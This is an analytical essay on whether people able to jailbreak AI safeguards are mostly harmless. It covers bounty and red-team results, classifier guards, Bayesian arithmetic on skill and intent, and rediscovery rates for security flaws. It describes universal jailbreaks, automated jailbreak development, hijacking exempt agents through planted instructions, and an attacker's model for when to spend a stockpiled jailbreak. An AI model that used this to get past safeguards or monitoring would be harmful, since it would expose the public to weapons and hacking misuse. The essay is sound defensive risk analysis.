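# Does the skill needed to bypass AI safeguards go with intent to misuse them?

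## What the assumption says, and what it does not

A large language model is an AI system trained on an enormous body of text to answer questions, write computer code and carry out tasks for its users. The most capable ones can provide enough knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security to be of some use to a person planning an attack, so the companies that build them add protections meant to stop them from giving anyone that help. People get past these protections, and how much that matters depends a good deal on who those people are. Developers' risk estimates often rely on the assumption that people able to defeat the protections are mostly researchers and hobbyists who mean no harm, while people who do mean harm mostly lack the skill. This assumption combines three claims, and some could be true while others are false.

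### Safeguards and jailbreaks

A safeguard is any measure that stops a deployed model from helping with harmful requests. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe how a developer might argue that the risk of misuse is low, and list the safeguards they expect leading companies to combine. The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests and uses classifier guards, separate models that read inputs and outputs in real time and block harmful ones. Identity checks make it harder for banned users to open new accounts. The developer also pays outsiders who report weaknesses, and fixes those weaknesses quickly.

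A jailbreak is an input strategy that gets a model to answer requests its safeguards should block. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in June 2026 that probably no provider can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. The useful question is therefore how much a jailbreak unlocks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a rough scale. A minor jailbreak gets an answer to a request that the safeguards block only out of caution and that is very unlikely to do harm. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks only a specific dangerous behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them.

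Universal jailbreaks get most of the attention because a jailbreak that extracts one answer and then stops working would be little help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. A person with a basic scientific education would have weeks or months of work ahead, with new problems at each stage. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes they would need dozens of detailed, correct answers over that time.

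In a public challenge, Anthropic invited people to get past an earlier version of its classifier guards on eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 participants who succeeded on the first question, only four succeeded on all eight. Those four spent about 50 hours on average, and none spent less than an estimated 33. Even after they had passed the first seven questions, the last one took at least three more hours. Their answers also tended to be less detailed than an unprotected model's, partly because participants moved on as soon as an answer passed.

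Definitions of "universal" vary, so results like these count as universal under some definitions but not others. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a briefing from a Washington think tank, counts a jailbreak as universal if the same added text works across many different requests, possibly in unrelated fields. Clymer and colleagues also require the response to be the same as unrestricted access would give, which the winning entries in the challenge mostly did not achieve. For judging risk, the sensible definition is somewhere between these two. A universal jailbreak works for most harmful questions in a domain, and it is serious if the answers are still good enough to use.

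This reasoning has a weakness, because a person might get a complete plan in one sitting and then carry it out without further help. Anthropic acknowledged this possibility and said it had no confident view of how likely it was. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a review of a later report by the company, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz took the possibility more seriously, arguing that if only one or two specific obstacles hold an attacker back, a single interaction could remove them. If he is right, the level of skill worth worrying about drops from that of the four people who finished the challenge towards that of the 339 who got one answer.

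### What bypass skill is, and what it is not

Bypass skill is the ability to find a working way past safeguards oneself. Using a method that someone else found can take no skill. Anthropic recalled that when it first set its safety target, universal jailbreaks were widely accessible and almost anyone could use them. For that reason, CNAS treats "diffusion", meaning how many people can obtain or reproduce a jailbreak, as a separate axis of severity. The person who finds a jailbreak may not be the one who does harm with it.

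The skill needed to bypass safeguards is also different from the skill needed to carry out the harm. Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks, published in July 2026, scores the two separately, so a jailbreak can score high on one and low on the other. One axis measures how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, which is a matter of hacking expertise. Another measures how much skill with language models it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.

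Getting past an AI's safeguards and succeeding at the harm are separate difficulties, as a trial described in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had the internet; the other also had Claude Opus 4, a model from May 2025, with its safeguards removed, so they needed no bypass skill. The second group scored 63% on average against 25% for the first, so the model did help, but everyone in the second group still made critical errors. Much stronger models have come out since, and the trial is a poor guide to how much those would help.

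This distinction is easy to miss, even in careful work. Clymer and colleagues built their risk estimate around the "novice actor", someone with little or no experience in the field where the harm would occur and less than $30,000 to spend. That definition doesn't limit the person's talent for jailbreaking. A software engineer with a grudge is a novice in virology but might be good at getting past a classifier guard. To cover such cases, Clymer and colleagues need a further premise, which to their credit they state: members of the red team, the people a developer pays to attack its safeguards, must be more competent on average than individual novice misusers. This is a claim about how skill and intent go together in the world, so testing the model cannot establish it.

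Who counts as having bypass skill also depends on the safeguard. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker reported that the same model took about five hours to jailbreak for requests about biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful categories. An article for GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, argued that ordinary conversation is often enough to draw out dangerous answers. So the group of people with bypass skill may be a few dozen for one domain and one company's model, and nearly everybody for another.

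### Three claims that sound alike

Some notation makes the differences visible. Let M mean that a person is a misuser, someone who wants a model's help to cause serious harm, and let S mean that a person has bypass skill. P(M | S) is then the share of skilled people who are malicious, and P(S | M) is the share of malicious people who are skilled. The assumption bundles together the following:

- The harmless-majority claim: most people with bypass skill are harmless. P(M | S) is below one half, and in most people's telling far below it.
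- The negative-correlation claim: misusers are less likely than other people to have bypass skill. P(S | M) is smaller than P(S | not M).
- The unskilled-misuser claim: most misusers lack bypass skill. P(S | M) is below one half.

The harmless-majority claim starts from the skilled people and asks how many of them are malicious. The unskilled-misuser claim starts from the malicious people and asks how many of them are skilled. Swapping one for the other is a very common mistake in reasoning about rare things. (Most people with a cough do not have tuberculosis. It doesn't follow that most people with tuberculosis have no cough.) Bayes's rule connects the two shares:

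P(M | S) = P(S | M) × P(M) / P(S)

P(M) is the base rate, the share of the whole population with harmful intent. A tiny base rate lowers P(M | S) almost regardless of P(S | M).

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose a model has 1,000,000 users, of whom 1,000 are malicious, a base rate of 0.1%. Suppose also that 1% of the harmless users, or 9,990 people, have bypass skill, while the share of malicious users who have it can vary.

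| Malicious users with bypass skill | Skilled and malicious | Skilled and harmless | Harmless share of the skilled | Correlation of skill and malice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 9,990 | 99.99% | negative |
| 1% | 10 | 9,990 | 99.9% | zero |
| 5% | 50 | 9,990 | 99.5% | positive |
| 50% | 500 | 9,990 | 95.2% | positive |
| 100% | 1,000 | 9,990 | 90.9% | positive |

If 1% of malicious users and 1% of everyone else have the skill, skill and intent are unrelated, and 9,990 of the 10,000 skilled people, or 99.9%, are harmless. If the rate among malicious users is instead 5%, five times that of everyone else, skill and intent are positively correlated, contrary to the assumption, but about 99.5% of skilled people are still harmless. A survey of a few hundred skilled people could easily fail to distinguish these two cases.

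In the bottom row, every malicious user can defeat the safeguards, which is the worst case, and more than nine in ten skilled people are still harmless. With these starting numbers, the claim that most skilled people are harmless is true for any value of P(S | M). It follows from the base rate and the fact that a fair number of harmless people have the skill, so the claim is safe to make but not very informative.

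A risk estimate depends on the number of skilled misusers, shown in the second column. That number rises a hundredfold between the 1% row and the bottom row, from 10 to 1,000, while the harmless share falls by only nine percentage points. So "the people who do this are mostly harmless" can be true whether there are 10 dangerous people or 1,000.

The other two claims matter more, but neither implies the other. In the 5% row, the unskilled-misuser claim is true, since 95% of malicious users lack the skill, but the negative-correlation claim is false. The reverse can happen when safeguards are weak. If 80% of harmless users and 60% of malicious ones could get past them, the correlation would be negative, but most misusers would still be skilled. The size of a correlation can also mislead. In the 5% row, the usual correlation coefficient is only about 0.013 because malicious users are such a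 small share of all users.

The harmless share of skilled people also depends on which population is counted. Suppose an online forum has 1,000 members, half of them malicious, with the same skill rates as the 5% row, where 1% of harmless people are skilled. The forum would have 25 skilled malicious members and 5 skilled harmless ones, so the harmless share of the skilled would fall to about 17%, even though the link between skill and intent is unchanged. A finding that jailbreakers are mostly harmless therefore applies to the population studied and may not hold in a criminal marketplace.

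The base rate of serious harmful intent is probably very low for catastrophic harm. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of developers' safety arguments, agreed that very few people want to build biological weapons even in theory. He added that people mostly don't act on such wishes, so nobody may do it until well after models have made it possible for some of them. If so, a lack of attacks is weak evidence about how many skilled misusers there are. The base rate is surely higher for fraud or ordinary hacking, so an argument based on the rarity of would-be mass murderers does not apply to those harms.

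### Why intent is hard to count

The example takes the labels "malicious" and "harmless" as given, but in practice nobody can determine them by looking at an account. Professionals hired to test a company's defences routinely write code that exploits software flaws, and so do criminal hackers. Anthropic wrote that the difference between such requests lies in who is doing the work and under what authorisation, but the text of a request often includes neither. For its Fable 5 model, Anthropic expected to block this kind of work for everyone until it had better ways of limiting access to people it knows to be legitimate, which amounts to no longer trying to infer intent from the request.

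The most harmful people in the population are no easier to describe. Anthropic noted in February 2026 that the motives of people who attempt mass murder sometimes remain unknown. It was also unsure how test results translate into real danger, and the first reason it gave was uncertainty about attackers' characteristics and skill levels.

The groups that researchers can observe are also the wrong ones for estimating P(S | M), the quantity that matters most. People who report jailbreaks for a reward have the skill and have chosen to come forward, so at best they provide evidence about P(M | S), and that evidence is heavily biased towards harmlessness. The other observable group is the misusers whom developers catch. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents case studies of operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas from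 cyber operations to biological misuse. Those cases provide evidence about malicious people, but only the ones who were noticed. Neither group includes misusers whose jailbreaks worked and who drew no attention, and P(S | M) depends on them.

The set of people who try to bypass safeguards can also change, and so can their intent. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a blog post from July 2026, argues that many competent attackers stay away from jailbreaking because current models are too weak for their purposes. As models improve, those people may start jailbreaking with skills they already have, so any measured share of skilled misusers can go out of date with the next release. Harmless users can also turn malicious. If one in every 200 of the skilled harmless users in the 5% row of the invented example did so, the number of skilled misusers would double from about 50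 to about 100. The harmless share of the skilled would fall only from 99.5% to 99.0%, which hardly any survey would detect.

People who accept this arithmetic still disagree about where the danger lies, and they hold roughly three positions. The first is that skilled people are mostly harmless and the few people who want to do serious harm will seldom manage a bypass by themselves, so safeguards that demand real skill remove most of the risk. The second is that the risk lies with a small number of capable attackers who keep their methods private, because they could do most of the damage whatever everyone else is like. The third is that the finder's intent matters less once a method is shared, because a method that a hobbyist discovers works equally well for a misuser who learns it. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* cites reports that the terrorist group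 Boko Haram already trains its members in jailbreaking.

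## The case that people able to bypass safeguards are mostly harmless

Even if they outnumber malicious people, harmless people who can bypass safeguards reduce risk only if their searching leaves fewer weaknesses for misusers to find. Anthropic has argued that it does, because harmless people look for jailbreaks and report them, and the company fixes each weakness before a misuser can get much use out of it. The argument dates back to 2024, and Anthropic has revised parts of it as results came in.

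### A race between finders

The public page for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for deciding what protections a model needs, includes an early plan for handling new jailbreaks (Anthropic, 2026). In October 2024, the company expected to learn of them either from classifiers that check conversations afterwards or from outsiders reporting them through a bug bounty, a standing programme that pays people for reporting weaknesses. Staff would then patch the weakness, adjusting the model's instructions in the meantime if no patch was ready.

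By May 2025 Anthropic had developed this plan into an argument about a misuser who finds a universal jailbreak alone and keeps it secret. Such a person would need the model's help for weeks or months, and during that time bounty hunters, red teams and people who post jailbreaks publicly would all be looking for weaknesses in the same safeguards. Once one of them found the misuser's jailbreak and Anthropic heard about it, the company could start fixing the weakness. To succeed, the misuser would have to be well ahead of everyone else combined, which Anthropic thought unlikely.

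A misuser who can't find a jailbreak might buy one, but the bounty makes that harder too. Any buyer could report the jailbreak to Anthropic and collect the reward, so a seller would have to deal only with people who keep quiet, and the misuser would have to be one of them. If each buyer had a one in ten chance of reporting it (an invented figure), the jailbreak would have a 59% chance of still being secret after five sales and a 12% chance after twenty. Buying also exposes the misuser to detection, since Anthropic pays outside firms to watch black markets. The company thought it unlikely that all the conditions for a successful purchase would hold at once. This argument is good for a jailbreak sold widely, but weaker for one sold to two or three buyers with criminal plans of their own, who would lose a working tool by reporting it.

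The bounty originally paid between $1,500 and $26,000, with more for jailbreaks that worked on more questions and gave better answers. Anthropic calculated that $26,000 for 50 hours of skilled work comes to $520 an hour. By the time of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the maximum was $45,000, or $900 an hour for the same 50 hours. An average of more than 100 hackers a month had been active since May 2025. They attack a free version of the model, where Anthropic can watch their attempts and use them to train its defences, so even a failed attempt is of some use.

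Bounty hunters also sometimes get access to safeguards before the public does. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invited researchers to attack classifiers that the company had not yet deployed. Anthropic has since said that it generally runs a dedicated bounty before any significant change to the system.

Anthropic tested the repair step directly. It split about 16,000 prompts from an earlier red-teaming exercise by date, used language models to write variations on the jailbreaks in the older half, trained a classifier on the results, and tried it on the newer half. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, though deployment could add days. The repair also raised the share of harmless material that the system wrongly blocked, from 17.9% to 21.5%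 on one set of difficult biology questions.

Both halves of the data came from the same exercise, so the test used more attacks by the same sort of people. Neither half included attacks by misusers working privately on different approaches. Anthropic did cite a separate result in which defences against one category of jailbreak also helped against unfamiliar ones.

The faster Anthropic repairs a weakness, the earlier a misuser has to find it. If a project needs T weeks of access and Anthropic takes R weeks to repair a weakness after it is first reported, the misuser has to find it T − R weeks before that report. An eight-week project needs a seven-week lead if the repair takes one week, but only a two-week lead if it takes six. If the repair takes eight weeks, the misuser can find the weakness on the same day a bounty hunter reports it and still finish.

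In its May 2025 plans, Anthropic expected that adjusting its classifiers would often take one to ten days, but it allowed weeks to months to respond to attacks that exposed a more basic flaw. A biological weapons project would also take weeks to months, so for the worst jailbreaks, there might be little protection even if a harmless person found them first.

### What the red-team figures measured

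The evidence that universal jailbreaks are hard to find came mainly from two exercises, both on earlier versions of the classifiers. In the first, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the system, and participants spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours on it, or about seven and a half hours each if all 405 took part. None found a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer most of the questions in about as much detail as an unprotected model would.

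The second exercise was the public challenge described earlier, in which the four successful participants needed about 50 hours on average. The invited group was large, but probably few of its members spent that long. The group's failure to find a universal jailbreak in 3,000 total hours is therefore less impressive than it sounds.

Some people in the challenge did have enough time, but it is hard to infer ability from the number who succeeded. The four who succeeded were 1.2% of the 339 people who got past the first question. The other 335 presumably include both people who tried hard and failed and people who got bored after an evening, and the published figures do not separate them. The success rate could be much higher among people willing to keep going for 200 hours. Someone set on mass murder may keep trying after a bounty hunter would have decided the money wasn't worth the work.

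In another respect the challenge was easier than a misuser's task. A grader scored participants' answers against a list of required details and gave them feedback. On the sixth question they needed at least 40 rounds of feedback. A misuser with a basic scientific education has no grader, and may not know which of two confident answers is wrong. The 50-hour average therefore describes people who knew when they had succeeded, which is probably the best support the exercise gives to the developers' side.

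The loss of quality in jailbroken answers, which the safeguards report repeatedly counts as a further protection, was also uneven. On the sixth question, passing answers averaged 6.0 points, compared with 9.6 for an unprotected model. On the second, the jailbreak did not lower quality, as passing answers averaged 4.8 points, compared with 4.4 for the unprotected model.

Anthropic itself noted several limits. The classifiers it later deployed might be easier to bypass than those in the challenge, because they were smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests. Difficulty also varied with the question, and a misuser's questions might be easier to get answered than the ones in the test. Classifier guards were not yet standard in 2025, and Anthropic expected attackers to improve with practice. The system it was about to release did block 98.3% of a stored set of jailbreaks, compared with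 93.1% for the system that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming, but those jailbreaks were old ones from an earlier bounty.

### From the race to scarcity

In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it knew of no universal jailbreak for its classifier guards made public since May 2025. This was a good result compared with its earlier forecast that effective ones would be available on 10–20% of days or fewer. Because people who post jailbreaks want others to see them, and Anthropic pays firms to look, nine months without a find is fairly strong evidence that public universal jailbreaks were rare. The firms had found none in private spaces either, but Anthropic noted that they might have failed to get into those spaces.

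Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent jailbreaks that bounty hunters and outside red teams had privately reported, but the work took longer than it had hoped. If fixes took weeks when the company had planned for days, a misuser would need less of a head start over the people who report jailbreaks to use one before it was fixed.

The company also changed its view of the lone misuser. In May 2025 it said such a person was unlikely to succeed, because of the race. In February 2026 it said success was plausible, but gave other reasons to think the danger was limited. Fairly extensive red-teaming had found only a few universal jailbreaks, and most of those seemed, in limited testing, to make the model's answers much worse. Many also exploited overlapping weaknesses, so fixing a known jailbreak might also block unreported ones. On black-market sales, the company kept its argument about the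 silent seller.

The intent of skilled people matters less if universal jailbreaks are scarce, because a misuser then has trouble finding one whether or not anyone else is looking. In a race, harmless finders protect everyone by being first. Overlap between jailbreaks, which lets one repair close several, still depends on harmless people because somebody has to report the first jailbreak. How much the overlap helps depends on the rediscovery rate, which is how often a second person independently finds the same weakness.

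It is also hard to establish that jailbreaks are scarce. Anthropic inferred this from what cooperative people had found, and it can't tell whether others exist that nobody has reported.

### What government testers found

The next edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out on 14 August and covered events up to 15 July. In his review, *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found the material on classifiers mostly familiar, but was struck that the UK AI Security Institute seemed much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. The institute is a British government body that has tested advanced AI systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

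Those other sources include the bounty programme, which has about a hundred active hackers a month. If one institute outperforms them, skill at this work is very unevenly spread, and the number of harmless searchers is a poor measure of how thoroughly they have searched. A single well-organised team with bad intentions might also find things the bounty hunters had missed. Mowshowitz doubted that even the institute was close to the limit of what a capable team could find.

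Part of the institute's advantage may be automation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that testers from the institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, found universal jailbreaks in the company's safeguards and built an automated system that developed a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. If software can do much of the searching, hours of human effort become a poor measure of how hard a jailbreak is to find, for misusers as well as testers.

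Access may also explain some of the institute's record at Anthropic. In a similar exercise at OpenAI, summarised by the law firm Burges Salmon, the institute found over a dozen weaknesses in the biosecurity safeguards for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. Unlike ordinary misusers, its testers had versions of the models that did not refuse requests, and they could read the safety monitor's reasoning. If the institute had comparable access at Anthropic, its record there overstates what an equally skilled outsider could do.

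The institute is on the defenders' side, and every weakness it reports is one fewer for a misuser to find. Its work makes defenders more likely to find weaknesses first, though it also casts doubt on how much the bounty programme was catching. Anthropic also wants its own red team to become better at finding jailbreaks than all its bounty participants combined. According to Mowshowitz, progress on this and related goals has been marginal. If Anthropic built such a team, its argument would depend much less on the goodwill of outsiders.

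Anthropic has also applied the idea of many searchers to people who are not harmless. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, described Anthropic's reasoning about AI agents that are exempt from the classifiers. Someone might hijack such an agent by planting instructions in material it reads, then use it to work on biological weapons. Anthropic thought serious help by this route extremely unlikely, because a reliable way of hijacking these agents would be valuable to anyone who wanted free use of the model for ordinary work, and no significant operation of that kind was known to have succeeded.

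The inference holds only if other people would notice a successful bypass. A thief has good reason not to tell Anthropic about a bypass that a bounty hunter would have good reason to report.

Anthropic also corrected its February rating of chemical and biological risk from "very low" to "low", as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). It did so because it had given models without the blocking classifiers to contractors, who therefore needed no skill at jailbreaking.

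### Cooperative people and everyone else

The red-team and bounty figures all come from people who agreed to take part. Anthropic approves its bounty hunters, who sign a non-disclosure agreement and work on eight set questions. The 405 were invited, and the people in the public challenge volunteered. Their results show roughly how hard the task is for interested, harmless people, but not what share of misusers have bypass skill, P(S | M).

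Some of the measurements also apply to misusers. A misuser and a hobbyist with the same abilities, time and tools should do about equally well against the same classifier. If a universal jailbreak takes a skilled person 50 hours, it would take a skilled misuser about 50 hours too. The figures don't show how many misusers have the ability or how long they would keep trying.

An invented example shows how much that matters. Suppose 100 harmless bounty hunters each search for ten hours a month, while each misuser searches full time, for 160 hours. Suppose also that there is one weakness, and each hour of anyone's work has the same small chance of finding it. The chance that a misuser finds it first is then the misusers' share of the total hours, which for m misusers is 160m / (160m + 1,000).

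| Misusers searching | Harmless share of searchers | Chance that a misuser is first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 14% |
| 5 | 95% | 44% |
| 20 | 83% | 76% |

With five misusers, 95% of the searchers are harmless, but a misuser still finds a bypass first nearly half the time. That misuser would also need a long enough lead to exploit it. For biological weapons, there may be far fewer than five skilled misusers working full time, and Anthropic's conclusion could well be right. But in that case the reassurance comes mostly from the low base rate of misusers, and the bounty figures add little. Anthropic now also invites outside researchers to report cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5. A guess that only one or two skilled misusers are searching would be much harder to defend in cybersecurity.

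The number of harmless people searching for jailbreaks is also uncertain. In May 2025 Anthropic observed that its classifiers block only a narrow range of topics and that people with legitimate work in those areas can apply for an exemption, so ordinary users have little reason to look for a jailbreak. Anthropic reasonably cited this as a reason to expect few public jailbreaks, but it also means that fewer harmless people are searching. The bounty is meant to attract more of them, and Anthropic said it would watch for signs that universal jailbreaks were worth more elsewhere. A reward is unlikely to sway a misuser who wants the blocked answers.

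Anthropic's classifiers that review conversations afterwards might have caught people who don't report the jailbreaks they find. In May 2025 the company thought these classifiers might show how often people were discovering jailbreaks. By February 2026 it had given this monitoring a lower priority because it had not found the results actionable enough, which left it relying mostly on reports from bounty hunters and testers, and on the firms it pays to watch forums and black markets. By August it was moving back towards examining many requests over time. According to rud.is, it planned to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, because the separate requests in a weapons project or hacking campaign can each look harmless.

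Bounty statistics do not cover uncooperative users, and such users exist. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked accounts whose use of its models could have supported the development of biological weapons. McPhillips reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that the company described five cases, in which users had got around regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research to evade its safeguards.

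## The case that a hidden, skilled minority carries the risk

Bounty and red-team results cover people who chose to come forward. The opposing view is that most of the danger comes from a small number of capable misusers who find their own way past safeguards, tell nobody, and use it when it suits them. Someone can hold this view and still accept that nearly every known jailbreaker is harmless.

### Who stays out of sight

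Researchers who find a jailbreak usually benefit from disclosing it, since that can bring a reward or a reputation, while misusers have reason to keep theirs secret because the developer may fix the weakness. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 harmless people and 50 misusers have each found a jailbreak, and that 30% of the harmless finders and 1% of the misusers become publicly known. An observer would expect to count 300 harmless finders and at most one misuser, and would conclude that well over 99% of finders are harmless, when the true figure is 95%. If there were ten times as many misusers, the true figure would fall to 67%, but the public record would barely change, because the observer would still see about 300 harmless finders and only five misusers.

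A few capable people can also account for most of the expected harm. Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out the same kind of attack with a model's help. Of these, 990 each have a one in 10,000 chance of success. The other ten can defeat the safeguards and handle the technical work, so they each have a one in 50 chance. The expected number of successful attacks is then about 0.1 from the 990 and 0.2 from the ten, so 1% of the people account for about two-thirds of the risk.

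That sum includes harm the ten would have done without AI. Uplift is what matters for a developer, meaning how much the model raises a person's chance of causing harm compared with the tools they would otherwise have. If each of the ten already had a 1.5% chance without the model, it adds only 0.05 expected attacks among them, compared with nearly 0.1 among the 990, whose unaided chance was close to zero. The argument therefore holds only if skilled misusers also gain a lot from the model, and experts may gain less than beginners.

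### Skilled people who have not started yet

Some capable attackers may be missing from the record because they have had no reason to try. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a July 2026 post, makes this point and adds that better models will make it worth spending more on the search for jailbreaks. For example, a criminal group would not try if it needed $50,000 of skilled labour to find a jailbreak and could earn only $20,000 from it today. If the earnings grew by $20,000 every 4.3 months, the search would pay for itself after about six and a half months, and nothing in the earlier record would have shown that the group existed.

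Whether such a group turns to jailbreaking also depends on its alternatives. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI systems' ability to find and fix software flaws, reports that by October 2025 AI agents could find, confirm and fix flaws in real software without human intervention. Within months, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could also find and confirm flaws. A hacker who can run such a model privately has less need to jailbreak a guarded one. This may permanently keep some skilled attackers out of jailbreaking, but it doesn't reduce the harm they do by other means.

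### When to use a jailbreak

The same post offers a simple calculation for an attacker who already has a jailbreak and must choose between using it now and saving it for a better model. It has two parts:

- The chance that the jailbreak still works halves every h months. After d months it is 2^(−d/h). A jailbreak can fail because the developer improves its safeguards, because somebody else finds and reports it, or because it doesn't carry over to the next model.
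- The value of a working jailbreak grows by one unit each time the capability of models doubles, which takes t months. After d months it is 1 + d/t. A jailbreak worth $100 today would be worth $200 after one doubling and $300 after two.

Multiplying the two gives the expected value of waiting d months:

U(d) = 2^(−d/h) × (1 + d/t)

Each month of waiting cuts the chance of success by a constant proportion, ln 2/h, and raises the value by a proportion of 1/(t + d), which shrinks as the wait gets longer. The attacker should stop waiting when the two proportions are equal, at d = h/ln 2 − t. If that number is negative, the attacker should use the jailbreak at once.

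The post sets t to 4.3 months, the recent doubling time that the evaluation group METR measured for the length of tasks AI systems can complete. The post has no measurement of h for jailbreaks, so the results below use several possible values.

| Half-life of the jailbreak, h | Best delay | Chance it still works then | Expected value, compared with 1 for immediate use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | none | 100% | 1.00 |
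| 4 months | 1.5 months | 78% | 1.04 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.22 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.90 |
| 60 months | 82 months | 39% | 7.78 |

Waiting is worthwhile only if the jailbreak's half-life is longer than about three months. Even at six months the case for waiting is weak, since the attacker gains 22% on average and accepts a 40% chance of ending up with nothing. Anyone who fears arrest, has rivals or needs money this month would use the jailbreak now. The post's conclusion that attackers may hold jailbreaks for months or years is arithmetically correct, but the longer waits require half-lives of a year or more.

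The assumption that value grows steadily matters a great deal, and the post concedes that it could be wrong in either direction. If value doubled with each doubling of capability, an attacker with a six-month half-life would always gain by waiting longer, and so would never use the jailbreak. If value levelled off, he would act sooner. Neither curve seems right for a biological weapon, because the model may be nearly useless to a particular person until it can solve the one problem that defeats him. In that case he would wait until it could, however long that took.

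The calculation also assumes that developers fix the jailbreaks they discover. If they don't, an attacker can use the same jailbreak now and again next year, so he has no reason to save it. Saving one makes sense only if the developer would fix it after seeing it used but wouldn't otherwise find it. The post calls it reasonably likely that some very well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, but gives no example.

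### How often two people find the same flaw

The half-life depends partly on the rediscovery rate. Computer security researchers have studied this rate for years because governments and criminals stockpile "zero-days", software flaws with no public fix.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a RAND Corporation study by Ablon and Bogart, examined records of 207 exploits, code that takes advantage of software flaws. The records came from a private group of researchers and covered 2002 to 2016. For 127 of the exploits, Ablon and Bogart could estimate how long the underlying flaw stayed secret. Half of these flaws lasted more than 5.07 years. A quarter became public within a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Outsiders found and disclosed 5.76% of the stock of flaws in a typical year and 0.87% in a typical 90-day period.

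Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found much higher rates in public records. They examined 2,679 serious flaws in four widely used programs and counted those that at least two different parties had reported. The rate was 12.7% overall, 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14.0% for Firefox, 21.9% for the Android operating system and 3.5% for OpenSSL, an encryption library with 57 flaws in the sample. These figures are revised. Herr and Schneier admitted in *What You See Is What You Get* (2017) that their first version had counted duplicates generated by Google's own testing software, and they withdrew a claim about what the rates implied for the US National Security Agency's stock of flaws.

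The gap is widest over short periods. Herr and colleagues found that after three months a second party had reported 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android ones, and they rejected RAND's figure of under 1%. They also objected that RAND's dataset was small and that nobody else could check it because it was secret. Ablon and Bogart believed their sample resembled what a sophisticated state might hold, but warned against generalizing from it to dissimilar flaws.

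Some of the disagreement comes from how each study counts. In RAND's survival estimate, half of a stock becomes public in five years. At a steady rate, that is about 13% a year, more than double RAND's own annual figure. One reason is that the survival estimate left out exploits whose fate was unclear and those that ordinary code changes had disabled, while the annual rate kept them in the total. On the survival estimate, the two studies' results are closer than their headline numbers are.

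They also measure different things. Herr and colleagues measured how often two parties report the same flaw to the software's maker. Ablon and Bogart measured how often the public finds flaws that a private group is keeping secret. A misuser with a secret jailbreak is like the private group in Ablon and Bogart's study, so the lower figures are probably the better guide to the chance that the public will find it.

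Both studies miss rediscoveries by people who keep quiet. According to the security news site CyberScoop, Ablon cautioned that RAND could count only the rediscoveries that became public, so another government might have found the same flaws and be using them. Herr and colleagues could count rediscoveries only until a fix came out, because few people report a flaw after that.

A larger study gives another reason to doubt that harmless searchers will find what misusers find. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 31,000 reports on Firefox and Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. In the versions that ordinary people use, about 9% of flaws had been reported independently by more than one person. But the types of flaw that bounty hunters reported differed significantly from the types that attackers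 exploited. If the same is true of jailbreaks, a developer that goes by how often bounty hunters duplicate one another's reports will overestimate its chance of hearing about a misuser's method.

### What the rate means for each side

A low rediscovery rate helps someone who finds a weakness and keeps quiet about it, because other people's reports seldom lead the developer to repair it. At a high rate, somebody harmless will probably find it too, and the advantage ends. The rate also matters to governments deciding whether to keep a flaw for spying. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* noted that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws live long enough, an official review acting in good faith would rarely vote to disclose one. Herr drew the opposite conclusion from his higher rates, telling CyberScoop that agencies should keep fewer flaws or examine them more strictly.

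A high rate of rediscovery helps defenders only if they repair flaws quickly, since more misusers will also find the same flaws in the meantime. A low rate, as Ablon and Bogart pointed out, could mean either that flaws are so plentiful that two searchers seldom find the same one, or that flaws are so hard to find that hardly anyone finds any. The first would be bad news for a developer, because each repair would leave a misuser plenty of other openings. The second would support Anthropic's view that universal jailbreaks are scarce.

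AI tools seem to have pushed rediscovery up sharply in 2026. Willy Tarreau, a developer quoted by Willison (2026), wrote that reports to the Linux kernel's security list had risen from two or three a week to between five and ten a day in about two years. He said duplicates, which had never happened before, now came in daily. Greg KH (2026), in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, wrote that different groups were reporting the same kernel flaws within the few days it took to merge a fix. In the same discussion, Bagnall (2026), who works on the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that maybe a third of valid security bugs were reported more than once. These are maintainers' impressions, but they suggest a rediscovery rate far above 5.76% a year.

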